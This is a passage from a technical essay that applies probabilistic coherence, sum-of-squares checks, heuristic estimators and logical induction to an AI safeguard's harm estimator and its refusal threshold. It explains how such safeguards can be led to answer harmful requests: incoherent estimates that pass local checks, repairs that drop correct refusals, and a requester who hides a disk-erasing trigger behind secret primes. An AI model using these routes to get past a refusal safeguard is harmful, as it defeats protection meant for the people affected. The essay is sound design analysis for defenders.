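These counts also assume that someone supplies the possible cases for each group. Dragonevskiy builds his groups from known rules of inference, which determine the cases. With arbitrary formulas, even a single statement may be a hidden contradiction, and checking for one can be as hard as any problem in NP. The ladder limits the computation needed to check logical relations we already know, but not to discover them.

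Local checks can miss an error that matters a great deal for refusals. Suppose a thief could misuse a stolen password in 100 mutually exclusive ways. The estimator gives each way a probability of 0.5% and gives "harm by any of these ways" 5%. Every group of up to 11 statements is coherent, because a group can include at most ten of the ways alongside the overall estimate, and those ten add up to exactly 5%. With a refusal threshold of 8%, the system answers the request, even though its separate estimates add up to 50%.

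A trader needs 12 contracts to make any guaranteed profit here, and there are about 1.2 quadrillion groups of 12 to search. Designers who already know that the 100 ways exclude one another can skip the search and compare the sum of the 100 numbers with 5%.

### Combining small groups with sums of squares

A stronger check combines the same small groups. *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* (Barak and Steurer, 2014) surveys the method, which starts from the fact that a square is never negative. For example, $a^2 + b^2$ is at least $2ab$ because their difference is $(a-b)^2$.

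To apply this to probabilities, let $x_A$ equal 1 if statement $A$ is true and 0 if it is false. The average value of $x_A$ is the probability of $A$, and the average of $x_A x_B$ is the probability that $A$ and $B$ are both true. The average of any squared expression must be at least zero. In the example of three routes at 50% each, no two routes can both occur, so all the products average zero. Since $x_A^2 = x_A$, we get

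$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1 - x_A - x_B - x_C)^2\bigr] = 1 - P(A) - P(B) - P(C) = 1 - 1.5 = -0.5.$$

The average of a square cannot be negative, so the estimates are incoherent. Checking each pair of statements separately did not reveal this, even though the calculation uses only the probabilities of single statements and of pairs. The same method works for the 100 ways to misuse a password. If $y$ stands for "harm by any of these ways", the average of $(y - x_1 - \dots - x_{100})^2$ is 5% − 50% = −45%.

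A pseudo-distribution is a set of numbers that passes all tests of this kind up to some limit, whether or not the numbers come from an actual probability distribution. For an even number $d$, a pseudo-distribution of degree $d$ assigns an "average" to every product of up to $d$ of the variables. The average of a weighted sum of these products must equal the weighted sum of their averages, the average of the constant 1 must be 1, and the square of any weighted sum of products of up to $d/2$ variables must have an average of at least zero.

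*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) describes how an algorithm can search for a pseudo-distribution that satisfies a list of constraints. The algorithm uses semidefinite programming, which optimizes over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. With 100 statements, the matrix has 101 rows for degree 2 and 5,051 for degree 4. For a fixed degree, the number of rows grows polynomially with the number of statements.

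If an estimator took its probabilities from a pseudo-distribution, no bettor could prove by low-degree sum-of-squares reasoning that a portfolio of bets gains at least one cent in every case. Every portfolio has an average gain of exactly zero at those prices, whereas such a proof would imply an average gain of at least one cent. A Dutch book may still exist, but without a proof of this kind. Conversely, if no such proof exists for any portfolio, the prices match those of some pseudo-distribution up to an arbitrarily small error. *A Ihara-Bass Formula for Non-Boolean Matrices and Strong Refutations of Random CSPs* (2022) states the general fact that low-degree proofs can derive every property shared by all low-level pseudo-distributions.

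Degree-2 tests miss some inconsistencies among three statements. Suppose each statement has a probability of 50%, and any two have a 75% chance of differing in truth value. At least two of the three truth values must match, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. The chances of differing can therefore add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 225%. These probabilities pass every degree-2 test but fail a degree-4 test and the ladder's check on triples. Triples and degree-2 squares thus catch different errors, and a designer with a small computing budget may want some of each.

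### How doubt accumulates along a chain of inferences

Another way to save computation is to break a large logical relation into small steps. For the 100 ways to misuse a password, designers could also ask for the probability of harm by way 1 or 2, then by way 1, 2 or 3, and so on. Each new total should equal the previous total plus the estimate for one more way, which is a relation among three statements. Ninety-nine such triples link the first way to the overall estimate, so the 45-point gap must now appear in at least one of them. But it could be spread evenly, leaving each triple off by only about 0.45 points, and an auditor who ignored discrepancies under half a point would miss all of it.

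Dragonevskiy gives a bound on how such small errors add up in a chain of inferences. As in the nerve-agent example, coherence limits the doubt about a conclusion (one minus its probability) to the sum of the doubts about its premises. He allows each step to break this rule by up to $\delta$. The chain starts from a statement $\psi_0$, and each of its $n$ steps combines the latest conclusion with at most $m$ further premises, each with a doubt of at most $\varepsilon$. The final conclusion $\psi_n$ then satisfies

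$$1 - P(\psi_n) \;\le\; \bigl(1 - P(\psi_0)\bigr) + n\,(m\varepsilon + \delta).$$

The table shows the lowest probability the estimator can give the conclusion if the chain starts at 99% and each step adds one premise with a probability of 99%.

| Steps | No error per step | Up to 0.5 points per step | Up to 2 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 97.5% | 96% |
| 10 | 89% | 84% | 69% |
| 30 | 69% | 54% | 9% |
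| 60 | 39% | 9% | no guarantee |
| 91 | 8% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

If the conclusion is that answering a request leads to harm, a system with an 8% threshold needs very little confidence in it to refuse. If the estimator makes no errors, the bound guarantees a refusal for chains of up to 91 steps. That limit falls to 60 steps if each step can be off by half a percentage point, and to 30 if each can be off by two points. The guarantee depends on the estimator checking every step, which it can do only if it has found the argument.

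A chain that concludes that answering is safe can have far fewer steps, because the remaining doubt has to stay below 8%. With the same premises, the bound guarantees this for only six steps without errors, four with errors of half a point, and two with errors of two points. A low threshold therefore makes long arguments useful for showing harm but nearly worthless for showing safety.

Dragonevskiy also claims that a trader can profit if the estimator is overconfident in the conclusion of a chain. The premises alone don't support this, because a conclusion can be true for reasons unrelated to the argument. A probability of 100% is therefore coherent even if the premises guarantee only 89%. A trader can instead exploit too much doubt about the conclusion. An estimator that underrates a harm it has good premises for will fail the check, but one that is far too sure a request is safe may pass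 it.

The bound also assumes the worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together. In the example above, it guarantees nothing after 100 steps. If the premises were independent, the chance that all 101 were true would be about 36%, and the conclusion would be at least that likely. That number is much more useful, but the premises may not be independent.

### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often assume independence when they can't prove something. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent, we expect about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of twin primes up to $N$. Correcting for known dependencies, such as the fact that $x+2$ is odd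 whenever $x$ is, raises this estimate by about 30%.

The same reasoning would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. We drop that prediction once we notice that one number in each such pair is even. A good method should therefore start by assuming independence and revise its estimate when someone points out a connection. The paper proposes looking for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess.

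*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. After a proof that the first of these digits is 5, the guess becomes 90.5, and after proofs for all twenty it reaches the true sum, 78. The estimator conditions on the calculations done so far, much as a Bayesian conditions on observations.

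The 2022 paper lists six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. It should get constants right, and its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms. It should respect proofs, so if an argument proves that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate should be too. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. Finally, it should presume that two quantities are independent unless an argument connects them. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

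Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows that an efficient algorithm can satisfy some of these laws together, but not if one more is added. He considers programs with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, where the task is to estimate the fraction of inputs for which the output is "yes". Linearity here means that the estimate for a program is the average of two estimates, one with a given input fixed to "no" and one with it fixed to "yes". Neyman gives a polynomial-time algorithm that satisfies linearity and respects proofs. It collects the constraints that the supplied arguments prove, finds numbers that satisfy all of them, and extends those numbers to other programs by a linear formula.

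The algorithm's estimates can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Neyman proves that no polynomial-time estimator can stay within that range and also meet the other two requirements unless there is a fast method for counting the solutions of a logical formula. Complexity theorists think such a method is even less likely to exist than a fast method for finding a single solution.

His proof uses formulas made of $k$ clauses, each joining three variables, some of them negated, with "or". If we choose the negations and the variables' truth values at random, each clause fails with probability 1/8, so the whole formula is true with probability $(7/8)^k$, and there is a short proof of this. For each way a clause can fail, there is also a short proof that the formula is false, so the estimates must average zero over all the inputs on which the clause fails that way.

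If no estimate can be negative, each of those estimates must be exactly zero. The remaining inputs make the formula true. Their estimates can be at most 1, and the overall average must still be $(7/8)^k$, so each must be exactly 1. The estimator is therefore right about every input. By linearity, it also gives the exact fraction of inputs that make any particular formula true, so it can count solutions.

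Rounding impossible values to the nearest possible one removes them but breaks linearity. If a program's two halves have estimates of −2% and 10%, the estimate for the whole is 4%. Rounding −2% up to zero makes the average of the halves 5% instead. Designers of a harm estimator would presumably still keep probabilities between 0% and 100% and accept some errors when estimates are added.

Estimates that satisfy the constraints can also be arbitrary. Neyman considers a version of his algorithm that picks the centre of the region of allowed values. Given three programs and no information about them, it estimates 50% for each. Adding the inequalities that hold for the conjunction of any three programs raises each estimate to 56%, although these inequalities contain no new information about any particular program. A safeguard that worked this way could change its estimate of harm merely because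 a user's request added another logically related statement to the calculation.

An estimator also should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects that one more argument will raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. A program could satisfy this law trivially by recognizing questions about its own future output and answering them with its current estimate. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried a version that measures errors over many random problems. For one simple class of problems, they proved that finding the exact best linear combination of even two arguments is as hard as counting solutions, because the best combination depends on how much the arguments overlap. Sampling can approximate the overlap, but it can take exponential time when the arguments are nearly the same.

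They leave open what an estimator should do with cherry-picked arguments, such as a calculation that adds up all the positive terms of a sum and omits the negative ones. This is a practical problem for a harm estimator, since the person making the request may choose which considerations to mention.

### What is partial coherence worth?

To decide how much computation to use for coherence, designers need to measure its benefit. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, suggests fixing a computing budget and choosing the estimator with the best accuracy score among those that run within it. He warns against scoring estimators by their worst case. Unless a program can solve the problem exactly, the best worst-case strategy is to answer 50% to every question, and a harm estimator doing this would refuse every request. MacFie prefers to average the score over the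 questions that come up in practice. That works for ordinary users, but people who want harmful answers choose their questions deliberately, so the average may not reflect the estimator's accuracy on those questions.

As Staffel argued, the right repair to incoherent probabilities improves accuracy whatever happens, so its benefit doesn't depend on which questions are common. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that some fully coherent repair does this under every continuous proper scoring rule, such as squared error. A scoring rule is proper if people get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

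In one example, a forecaster gives 95% to an event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. The nearest coherent probabilities, by squared distance, are 75% for both. Switching to them reduces the total squared error in all three possible cases.

| What happens | Error with 95% and 55% | Error with 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Both events occur | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Only the broader event occurs | 1.105 | 0.625 |
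| Neither occurs | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The reason is geometric. Let $p$ be the incoherent set, $p^*$ the nearest point of the convex solid of coherent sets, and $v$ any possible case, written as a list of ones and zeros. The line from $p^*$ to $p$ and the line from $p^*$ to any case $v$ form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras

$$\|p^* - v\|^2 \;\le\; \|p - v\|^2 - \|p - p^*\|^2.$$

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance that the probabilities moved.

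This argument works for any convex set that contains all the possible cases, and Dragonevskiy uses it to show that a repair at any level of his ladder also reduces the total squared error. A system that has only enough compute to make its triples coherent still becomes more accurate by doing so. It can also apply one rule at a time and stop when the budget runs out, because each correction moves its estimates to the nearest point of a convex set that contains the truth.

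Partial corrections also help, as Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue in "Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?" The same geometry implies that, for squared error, moving halfway to the nearest coherent estimates achieves three-quarters of the improvement that a full correction guarantees. In the access-code example, this means changing 4%, 5% and 6% to 3.5%, 4.5% and 6.5%.

### Why a better total score may not lead to a better refusal

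These guarantees apply to the total error, but a refusal depends on a single estimate. For example, moving the access-code estimates to 3%, 4% and 7% still leaves the estimate of harm by either route under the 8% threshold.

The repaired estimate for "either route" may be less accurate than the original. If no harm occurs, the squared error for "either route" rises from 0.0036 to 0.0049, and the total error falls only because the errors for the separate routes fall by slightly more. If the thief uses route A, the estimate for "either route" improves but the estimate for route A gets worse.

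Repairing incoherent estimates can also remove a correct refusal. If two wordings of a harmful request get harm estimates of 3% and 10%, the nearest coherent estimate is 6.5% for both. This lowers the total squared error whether or not harm occurs, but a system with a refusal threshold between 6.5% and 10% now answers both wordings instead of one.

Dragonevskiy found a similar problem when he repaired a small language model's answers without retraining it. On pairs of a statement and its negation, the share of correct yes-or-no answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. On pairs of paraphrases, it fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. The theorem does not rule this out, because a yes-or-no answer depends on whether an estimate is above or below 50%, just as a refusal depends on whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

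The choice of scoring rule can also decide whether the system answers a request. With 100 ways to misuse a password, the nearest coherent set in squared distance raises the overall estimate from 5% to only about 5.4%, because it spreads the 45-point gap evenly over 101 numbers. Each separate estimate falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes such large proportional changes more heavily, so its repair raises the overall estimate to about 15% and lowers each separate one to 0.15%. Both repairs are coherent, and each improves the total score under its own rule in every possible case, but the system would answer the request after the first and refuse it after the second.

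If designers knew how reliable the estimator was, they would have a reason to prefer one repair over another. Suppose its typical error for "either route" in the access-code example is twice as large as for each separate route. If we weight the squared errors accordingly, two-thirds of the 3-point correction goes to the overall estimate. The repaired numbers are 3.5%, 4.5% and 8%, and the system refuses, whereas it would answer if all three estimates were equally reliable. Designers can't work out these weights from the logical relations among the statements, so they need records of how often each kind of estimate turned out to be right.

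## What does logical induction guarantee, and when?

So far the estimator has had a fixed computing budget. If it keeps running, it can find more proofs and correct its estimates. One natural requirement is that these estimates converge to coherent values as running time grows without limit. Abram Demski described an algorithm that meets this requirement in 2012.

*Inductive Coherence* explains why this requirement is too weak. An algorithm can give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof, then switch to 100%. Each estimate still converges to the right value, so the limit is coherent, but the requirement doesn't constrain the estimates at any finite stage. For example, a harm estimator could give a 2% probability that a program erases the disk, and keep that estimate until it has traced the program to the end. If the tracing takes a century, the estimate is useless to a system that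 has to answer today.

The paper's remedy is to place requirements on whole sequences of sentences. A sequence is quickly computable if one program can write out its $n$th sentence, $\varphi_n$, in a time that grows polynomially with $n$. Let $M_n(\varphi)$ be the probability that an algorithm gives to $\varphi$ at stage $n$. The main requirement applies to three quickly computable sequences where, for every $n$, there is a proof that exactly one of $\varphi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ is true. Their probabilities must satisfy

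$$M_n(\varphi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n) \to 1.$$

The probability of a contradiction must also tend to 0, and $M_n(\varphi_n)$ must converge whenever each sentence in the sequence $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ provably implies the next.

These rules are enough to deal with paraphrases. Suppose that $\varphi_n$ and $\psi_n$ are provably equivalent for every $n$. Exactly one of $\varphi_n$, "not $\varphi_n$" and a contradiction is true, and the same holds if $\psi_n$ replaces $\varphi_n$ as the first sentence. The estimates for each triple therefore have a sum that tends to 1, and subtracting one sum from the other gives $M_n(\varphi_n) - M_n(\psi_n) \to 0$. So if a program can generate an endless list of requests, each with a provably equivalent rewording, the gap between the two harm estimates shrinks to zero along the list. This holds even if the shortest proofs of equivalence grow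 so quickly that the estimator never finds them in time.

The algorithm that achieves this is extremely slow. At stage $n$ it considers $2^n$ random programs, runs each for up to $2^n$ steps, treats their outputs as claims, and discards the claims it can refute with proofs of length up to $2^n$. At stage 40, that is about a trillion programs, each run for up to about a trillion steps. The criterion also leaves out statistical patterns, so it doesn't require an estimator to give a probability of about 10% to a remote digit of pi being a 7.

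### Prices, proofs and traders

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, covers both kinds of pattern with a single criterion. It treats the estimator as a market. On each day $n$, the estimator posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\varphi$. At that price, traders can buy or sell contracts that pay 1 euro if $\varphi$ is true. A day is one round of computation and can take any amount of real time.

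Meanwhile, a deductive process slowly publishes proved sentences. On day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A good estimator should give theorems high probabilities long before the process publishes them. The paper notes that the process could also publish non-mathematical sentences, such as descriptions of the pixels of a webcam image, so for a harm estimator it could publish facts from incident reports.

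A trader is a program that takes the number $n$ and outputs a trading strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The strategy sets how many contracts to buy or sell as a function of the prices on that day and all earlier days. This function must be continuous, so a tiny change in price cannot flip a trader from buying heavily to selling heavily.

Some contracts never pay out, because nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence. To value them, the paper considers every way of making sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything published so far. These are the plausible worlds of day $n$. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, including the cash that changes hands, then $\mathbb{W}(T_1 + \dots + T_n)$ is the trader's net worth on day $n$ in the world $\mathbb{W}$. A trader exploits the estimator if the set

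$$\bigl\{\, \mathbb{W}(T_1 + \dots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the estimator.

Suppose the estimator always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one contract a day, and the proof appears on day 100. Before then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, where the trader is down by as much as 49.50 euros. From day 100, every contract is worth a euro, and the trader's gain grows by 50 cents a day forever. A Dutch book must make a profit in every possible case straight away, whereas this trader takes a limited risk first. The criterion is also less strict, because the estimator may lose money to every trader as long as no trader with limited losses can make unlimited gains.

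Traders can profit from inconsistent prices even if no contract ever pays out. Suppose a trader buys ten contracts on $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten on $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 euros in total. If a proof of "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" then appears, the contracts are worth at least 10 euros in every plausible world, even if neither sentence is ever proved. This is useful for a safeguard, because if the system refuses a request, we may never find out whether an answer would have led to harm.

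### How the algorithm sets prices

The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. The algorithm first lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping any program that runs longer than its polynomial allows, so the list contains every polynomial-time trader and no slower ones. On day $n$, only the first $n$ traders take part.

Next, the algorithm limits the traders' losses. For each whole number $b$, it makes a copy of each trader with budget $b$ and scales down the copy's trades whenever they could take its net worth below $-b$ in some plausible world. It multiplies the trades of the $k$th trader's copy with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$, so traders further down the list and copies with larger budgets have less influence. It then combines all these trades into a single trader.

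The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader cannot gain. Let $T_\varphi(p)$ be the number of contracts on $\varphi$ that it buys at prices $p$, with a negative number for a sale. Consider the rule

$$p_\varphi \;\mapsto\; \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p_\varphi + T_\varphi(p))\bigr),$$

which raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. Because the strategies are continuous, so is this rule, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is already 1 and sells it only if its price is already 0. Neither trade can make money in any world.

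For example, suppose one trader pushes the price of a sentence towards 30% by buying $0.3 - p$ contracts at price $p$, and another with half the influence pushes it towards 60% by buying $0.6 - p$. At a price of 40%, the first sells 0.1 contracts and the second buys 0.2, which counts as 0.1 because of its smaller influence. The orders cancel, so the algorithm can set the price at 40%.

For the stolen access code, a trader could buy contracts on "harm by either route" and sell contracts on the separate routes, in proportion to the gap between the sum of their prices and the price for either. This trader stops only when the gap is zero, so it rules out prices of 4% and 5% for the separate routes with 6% for either. It would stop at 3%, 4% and 7%, or at three zeros, and other traders have to determine which of these the market settles on.

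The algorithm only approximates the fixed point, so the combined trader can gain up to $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, which adds up to less than 1 over all days. If any trader exploited the estimator, one of its budgeted copies would too. The other copies can lose at most 2 in total after scaling, so the combined trader's gains would also grow without limit. But those gains stay below 1, so no trader can exploit the estimator.

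### Early recognition of patterns

The paper's theorems follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for any estimator that meets it, whatever algorithm it uses. Most of the proofs show that if an estimator lacked some desirable property, a polynomial-time trader could use that flaw to make unlimited gains.

The estimate for any fixed sentence converges to a limit, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$. If the harm estimate for a request swung between 6% and 10% forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 6 cents and sell at 10, making 4 cents each time. With an 8% refusal threshold, the system's decision on any fixed request therefore eventually stops changing, unless the limit is exactly 8%, in which case the estimate could keep crossing the threshold forever by smaller and smaller amounts.

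The limits are also coherent with each other. The estimator only approaches these values, so this is consistent with the proof that no program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic. The limits do not satisfy the extra condition that forced the probability of eventual erasure to be exactly 0 for a program that never erases the disk. If the axioms cannot prove that such a program is harmless, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives eventual erasure a probability above zero. But the estimate that is probably more useful for a safeguard, the probability that the program erases the disk within $f(n)$ steps, tends to zero for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows.

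A stronger result covers patterns that the estimator has no time to verify. If a polynomial-time program generates a sequence of theorems $\varphi_n$, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \to 1.$$

Suppose someone writes a generator of disk-erasing programs, and each program takes so much longer than the last that the estimator cannot finish running the $n$th program by day $n$. Running the $n$th program to the end would prove that it erases the disk, so the claim that it does is a theorem. For large enough $n$, the estimator will still give this claim a probability close to 100% by day $n$. If it kept returning 40% for these claims, a trader could buy a contract on one claim for 40 cents, wait for the proof, collect a euro and buy a contract on the next claim.

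The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy's relationship with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas by intuition, often without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones he could not yet prove.

The same reasoning applies to relations among several statements. For efficiently generated pairs of provably equivalent requests, with $\varphi_n$ and $\psi_n$ as the claims that answering them leads to harm,

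$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{P}_n(\psi_n) \to 0.$$

If two equivalent claims have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and wait for the deductive process to show that they are equivalent. For a sequence of access codes that each work only once, the estimates for the two routes must eventually add up to the estimate that one or the other is used. Traders can also combine many statements, so the check isn't limited to pairs and triples. For an endless series of passwords, each with 100 mutually exclusive ways to misuse it, the gap between the sum of the 100 separate estimates and the estimate for misuse in any of these ways also shrinks to zero.

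Even as the gap shrinks, the system may decide differently on the two wordings. If it estimates 7.99% for one and 8.01% for the other, it answers the first and refuses the second. The decisions must agree only if the estimates stay some fixed distance from the threshold.

### Calibration depends on outcomes

Other theorems deal with accuracy. Let $t_i$ be 1 if $\varphi_i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let the weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, pick out an infinite set of days by some efficient rule, such as the days when the estimate is between 4% and 6%. The estimator's average bias on those days is

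$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\bigl(\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i) - t_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}.$$

*Logical Induction* proves that this average returns arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If it converges at all, it converges to zero.

The weaker first statement is necessary because outcomes can come in correlated blocks. Suppose requests arrive in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a fact nobody can compute in time makes each block either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, with even odds. An estimate of 50% is then reasonable for every request. But if the block of 1,000 is harmful, at least 90% of the first 1,111 requests were harmful, and if the next 10,000 are harmless, at least 90% of all requests so far were harmless. The observed share of harmful requests is far from 50% most of the time, even though nobody could have made better estimates. Something similar could happen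 if a newly discovered software flaw made a whole family of requests dangerous at once.

The estimator's bias on the selected cases converges to zero if a polynomial-time program can determine each case's outcome before the estimator faces the next one. Harm estimators rarely get such prompt feedback, and after a refusal nobody observes what would have happened. The calibration theorems apply only to statements that the deductive process eventually settles, so for refused requests a designer has to rely on the theorems about logical relations between statements.

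The criterion also closes the gap that *Inductive Coherence* left. If one in ten sentences in a sequence is true, and no efficient rule can pick out a subset with a different share of truths, the estimates tend to 10%. Likewise, if one in twenty requests of some kind is harmful and no efficient rule can pick out the harmful ones, the estimates tend to 5%, and a safeguard with a threshold of 8% eventually answers all of them. The estimator is working as intended, so the designers are responsible for the resulting harm because they chose that threshold.

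### Estimates about the estimator itself

An estimator that reasons well should not expect its own estimates to drift in a known direction. A logical inductor, meaning any estimator that meets the criterion, has this property in the limit. If $f(n)$ is some later day and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the estimator's expectation on day $n$, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\bigr] \to 0.$$

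If the estimate of harm is 5% today but the estimator expects it to average 10% after another hour of computation, the estimate should already be 10%. A related theorem about trust is, roughly, that if the estimator supposes it will later give a claim a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it already gives the claim at least 95%.

Neither theorem makes further computation pointless. An estimate of 5% today is consistent with a one-in-ten chance that another hour of work will raise it to 50% and a nine-in-ten chance that it will fall to zero. If the system refuses when the estimate is above 8%, it would answer now, but it might refuse after another hour of work. Logical induction can't be used to decide whether to wait, because the algorithm has no way to choose which questions should get more computation.

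Statements about the estimator's own output can be paradoxical. Suppose that a certain kind of request leads to harm whenever the system answers it, and that designers carelessly ask the estimator whether harm *will* occur. If the system answers only when the estimate is below 8%, then any estimate below 8% makes harm certain, and any estimate of 8% or more makes it impossible.

Traders with abrupt strategies could exploit this at any price, by buying below 8 cents and selling at 8 cents or above. The continuity requirement rules out such traders, because a trader that moves continuously from buying to selling has to pass through a price at which it does neither. The paper proves that for a sequence of such statements the estimates converge to 8%, so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. If the share of true statements has a limit, that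 limit is 8%. The system would then answer about 8% of these requests, and every answer would cause harm. Designers can avoid this by asking how likely harm is *if* the system answers, which for these requests is 100%.

### What can a deployed system rely on?

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually, and the criterion doesn't specify when that is. One theorem in the paper shows that a logical inductor still meets the criterion if its estimates for every sentence on the 23rd day are replaced with zeros, because one day's losses are finite. A safeguard that used those estimates would answer every request it received that day.

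Even without sabotage, estimates can be badly incoherent early on. In one of the paper's examples, the estimator gives 12% to "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" on day 17 but only 1% to $\psi$. The usual formula for the probability of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ then gives 1,200%, which the paper's definition caps at 100%. A harm estimator depends heavily on such conditional probabilities, since each request is new evidence.

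The paper proves that no program can work out in general how long to wait for a provable sentence's probability to get close to 1 and stay there. Suppose there were a computable function $f(\varphi, \varepsilon)$ such that every provable sentence $\varphi$ has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ on all days after $f(\varphi, \varepsilon)$. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and the other for some $\varepsilon$ and some day after $f(\varphi, \varepsilon)$ on which the probability is $1 - \varepsilon$ or less. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting probability is below 1, so only the second succeeds. But no procedure can decide provability for a theory that can describe arbitrary computations, so no such function exists.

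The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It finds its prices by trying one candidate list after another, and for each list it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences the traders use. The number of combinations can double with each extra sentence. The paper gives no running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices.

Total losses can be finite and still enormous. By combining two of the paper's lemmas, we can work out a limit for this particular algorithm. The combined trader gains at most 1, and the other copies can lose at most 2, so the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gains at most

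$$3 \cdot 2^{\,k+b}.$$

Suppose the twentieth trader on the list looks for single-use access codes and earns 3 cents each time the estimates miss the addition rule by 3 percentage points. It takes no risk once the relation is proved, so a budget of 1 is enough. The limit is then about 6.3 million euros, which allows around 210 million such errors. A program that can recognize access codes would probably come much later in the list, and each further place doubles the limit. The actual losses may be far smaller, but the two lemmas guarantee only that they stay within the limit.

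A trader's profit is also a poor measure of harm. A trader makes the same profit from a 3-point error whether it concerns a prank or a nerve agent, and the criterion can be met whether the errors come before or after the system's first dangerous request. A guarantee that the errors eventually stop mattering therefore comes too late if a single wrong answer can cause the harm the safeguard exists to prevent.

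Finally, the person making a request may have an advantage over every trader. Someone with a large computer could spend longer on a single request than the estimator can. Others can easily construct a problem that is hard to solve. For example, someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and writes a program that erases a disk if the smaller prime ends in 77. Large primes are spread evenly over 40 possible two-digit endings, so an estimator that cannot factor the product would reasonably put the risk at 2.5%. The system therefore runs the program, which erases the disk because the asker chose a smaller prime that ends in 77. After enough of these requests, traders could profit by betting that programs of this kind are harmful, which would push the estimates up, but the programs would already have erased several disks.

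### A standard rather than a design

The paper states that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compares them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight and shifts weight towards those that predict well. No computer can run it, but practical methods that combine the forecasts of many models use the same idea and often work well.

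On this view, logical induction contributes a new way to combine models. Each hypothesis in Solomonoff's scheme has to predict the data, but a trader can contribute without predicting anything, just by detecting inconsistent prices. For example, a program that can detect only when "not not $\varphi$" and $\varphi$ have different prices can improve estimates about chemistry.

The construction works equally well with a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time, though the estimator would then recognize fewer patterns. The paper suggests picking a narrow domain and a modest set of fast traders, and using standard methods such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. In 2016 the paper left open the empirical question of whether such an algorithm would learn to respect logical relations in practice. It also left open how running time trades off against speed of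 convergence.

The impossibility result about rates matters less for a narrow domain, because its proof requires a language that can describe arbitrary computations. If an estimator handles only questions that a known procedure can settle within a known time, the proof doesn't apply, and a useful bound may exist. Someone would still have to prove the bound for that estimator.

Defenders can also say that any reasonable criterion has to allow finite losses, because an estimator that starts out ignorant of a pattern must make some mistakes before learning it. This seems right as a defence of the criterion, but it gives designers a reason not to let the estimator learn on live requests.

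No finite record of estimates can show whether an estimator meets the logical induction criterion, because changing its estimates on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it does. An auditor who finds estimates of 3% and 10% for two wordings of the same request has found a real fault, but not a violation of the criterion. The arbitrage profit on a chosen list of questions is a much cruder standard, but an auditor can calculate it in an afternoon. The criterion is more useful for judging designs on paper, where someone might prove that a training method fails the criterion because it would leave the same gap between paraphrases however long it ran.

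### Learning which requests to refuse

A safeguard has to act on its estimates, but logical induction does not cover decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a counterpart that does. Its agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives one between 0 and 1.

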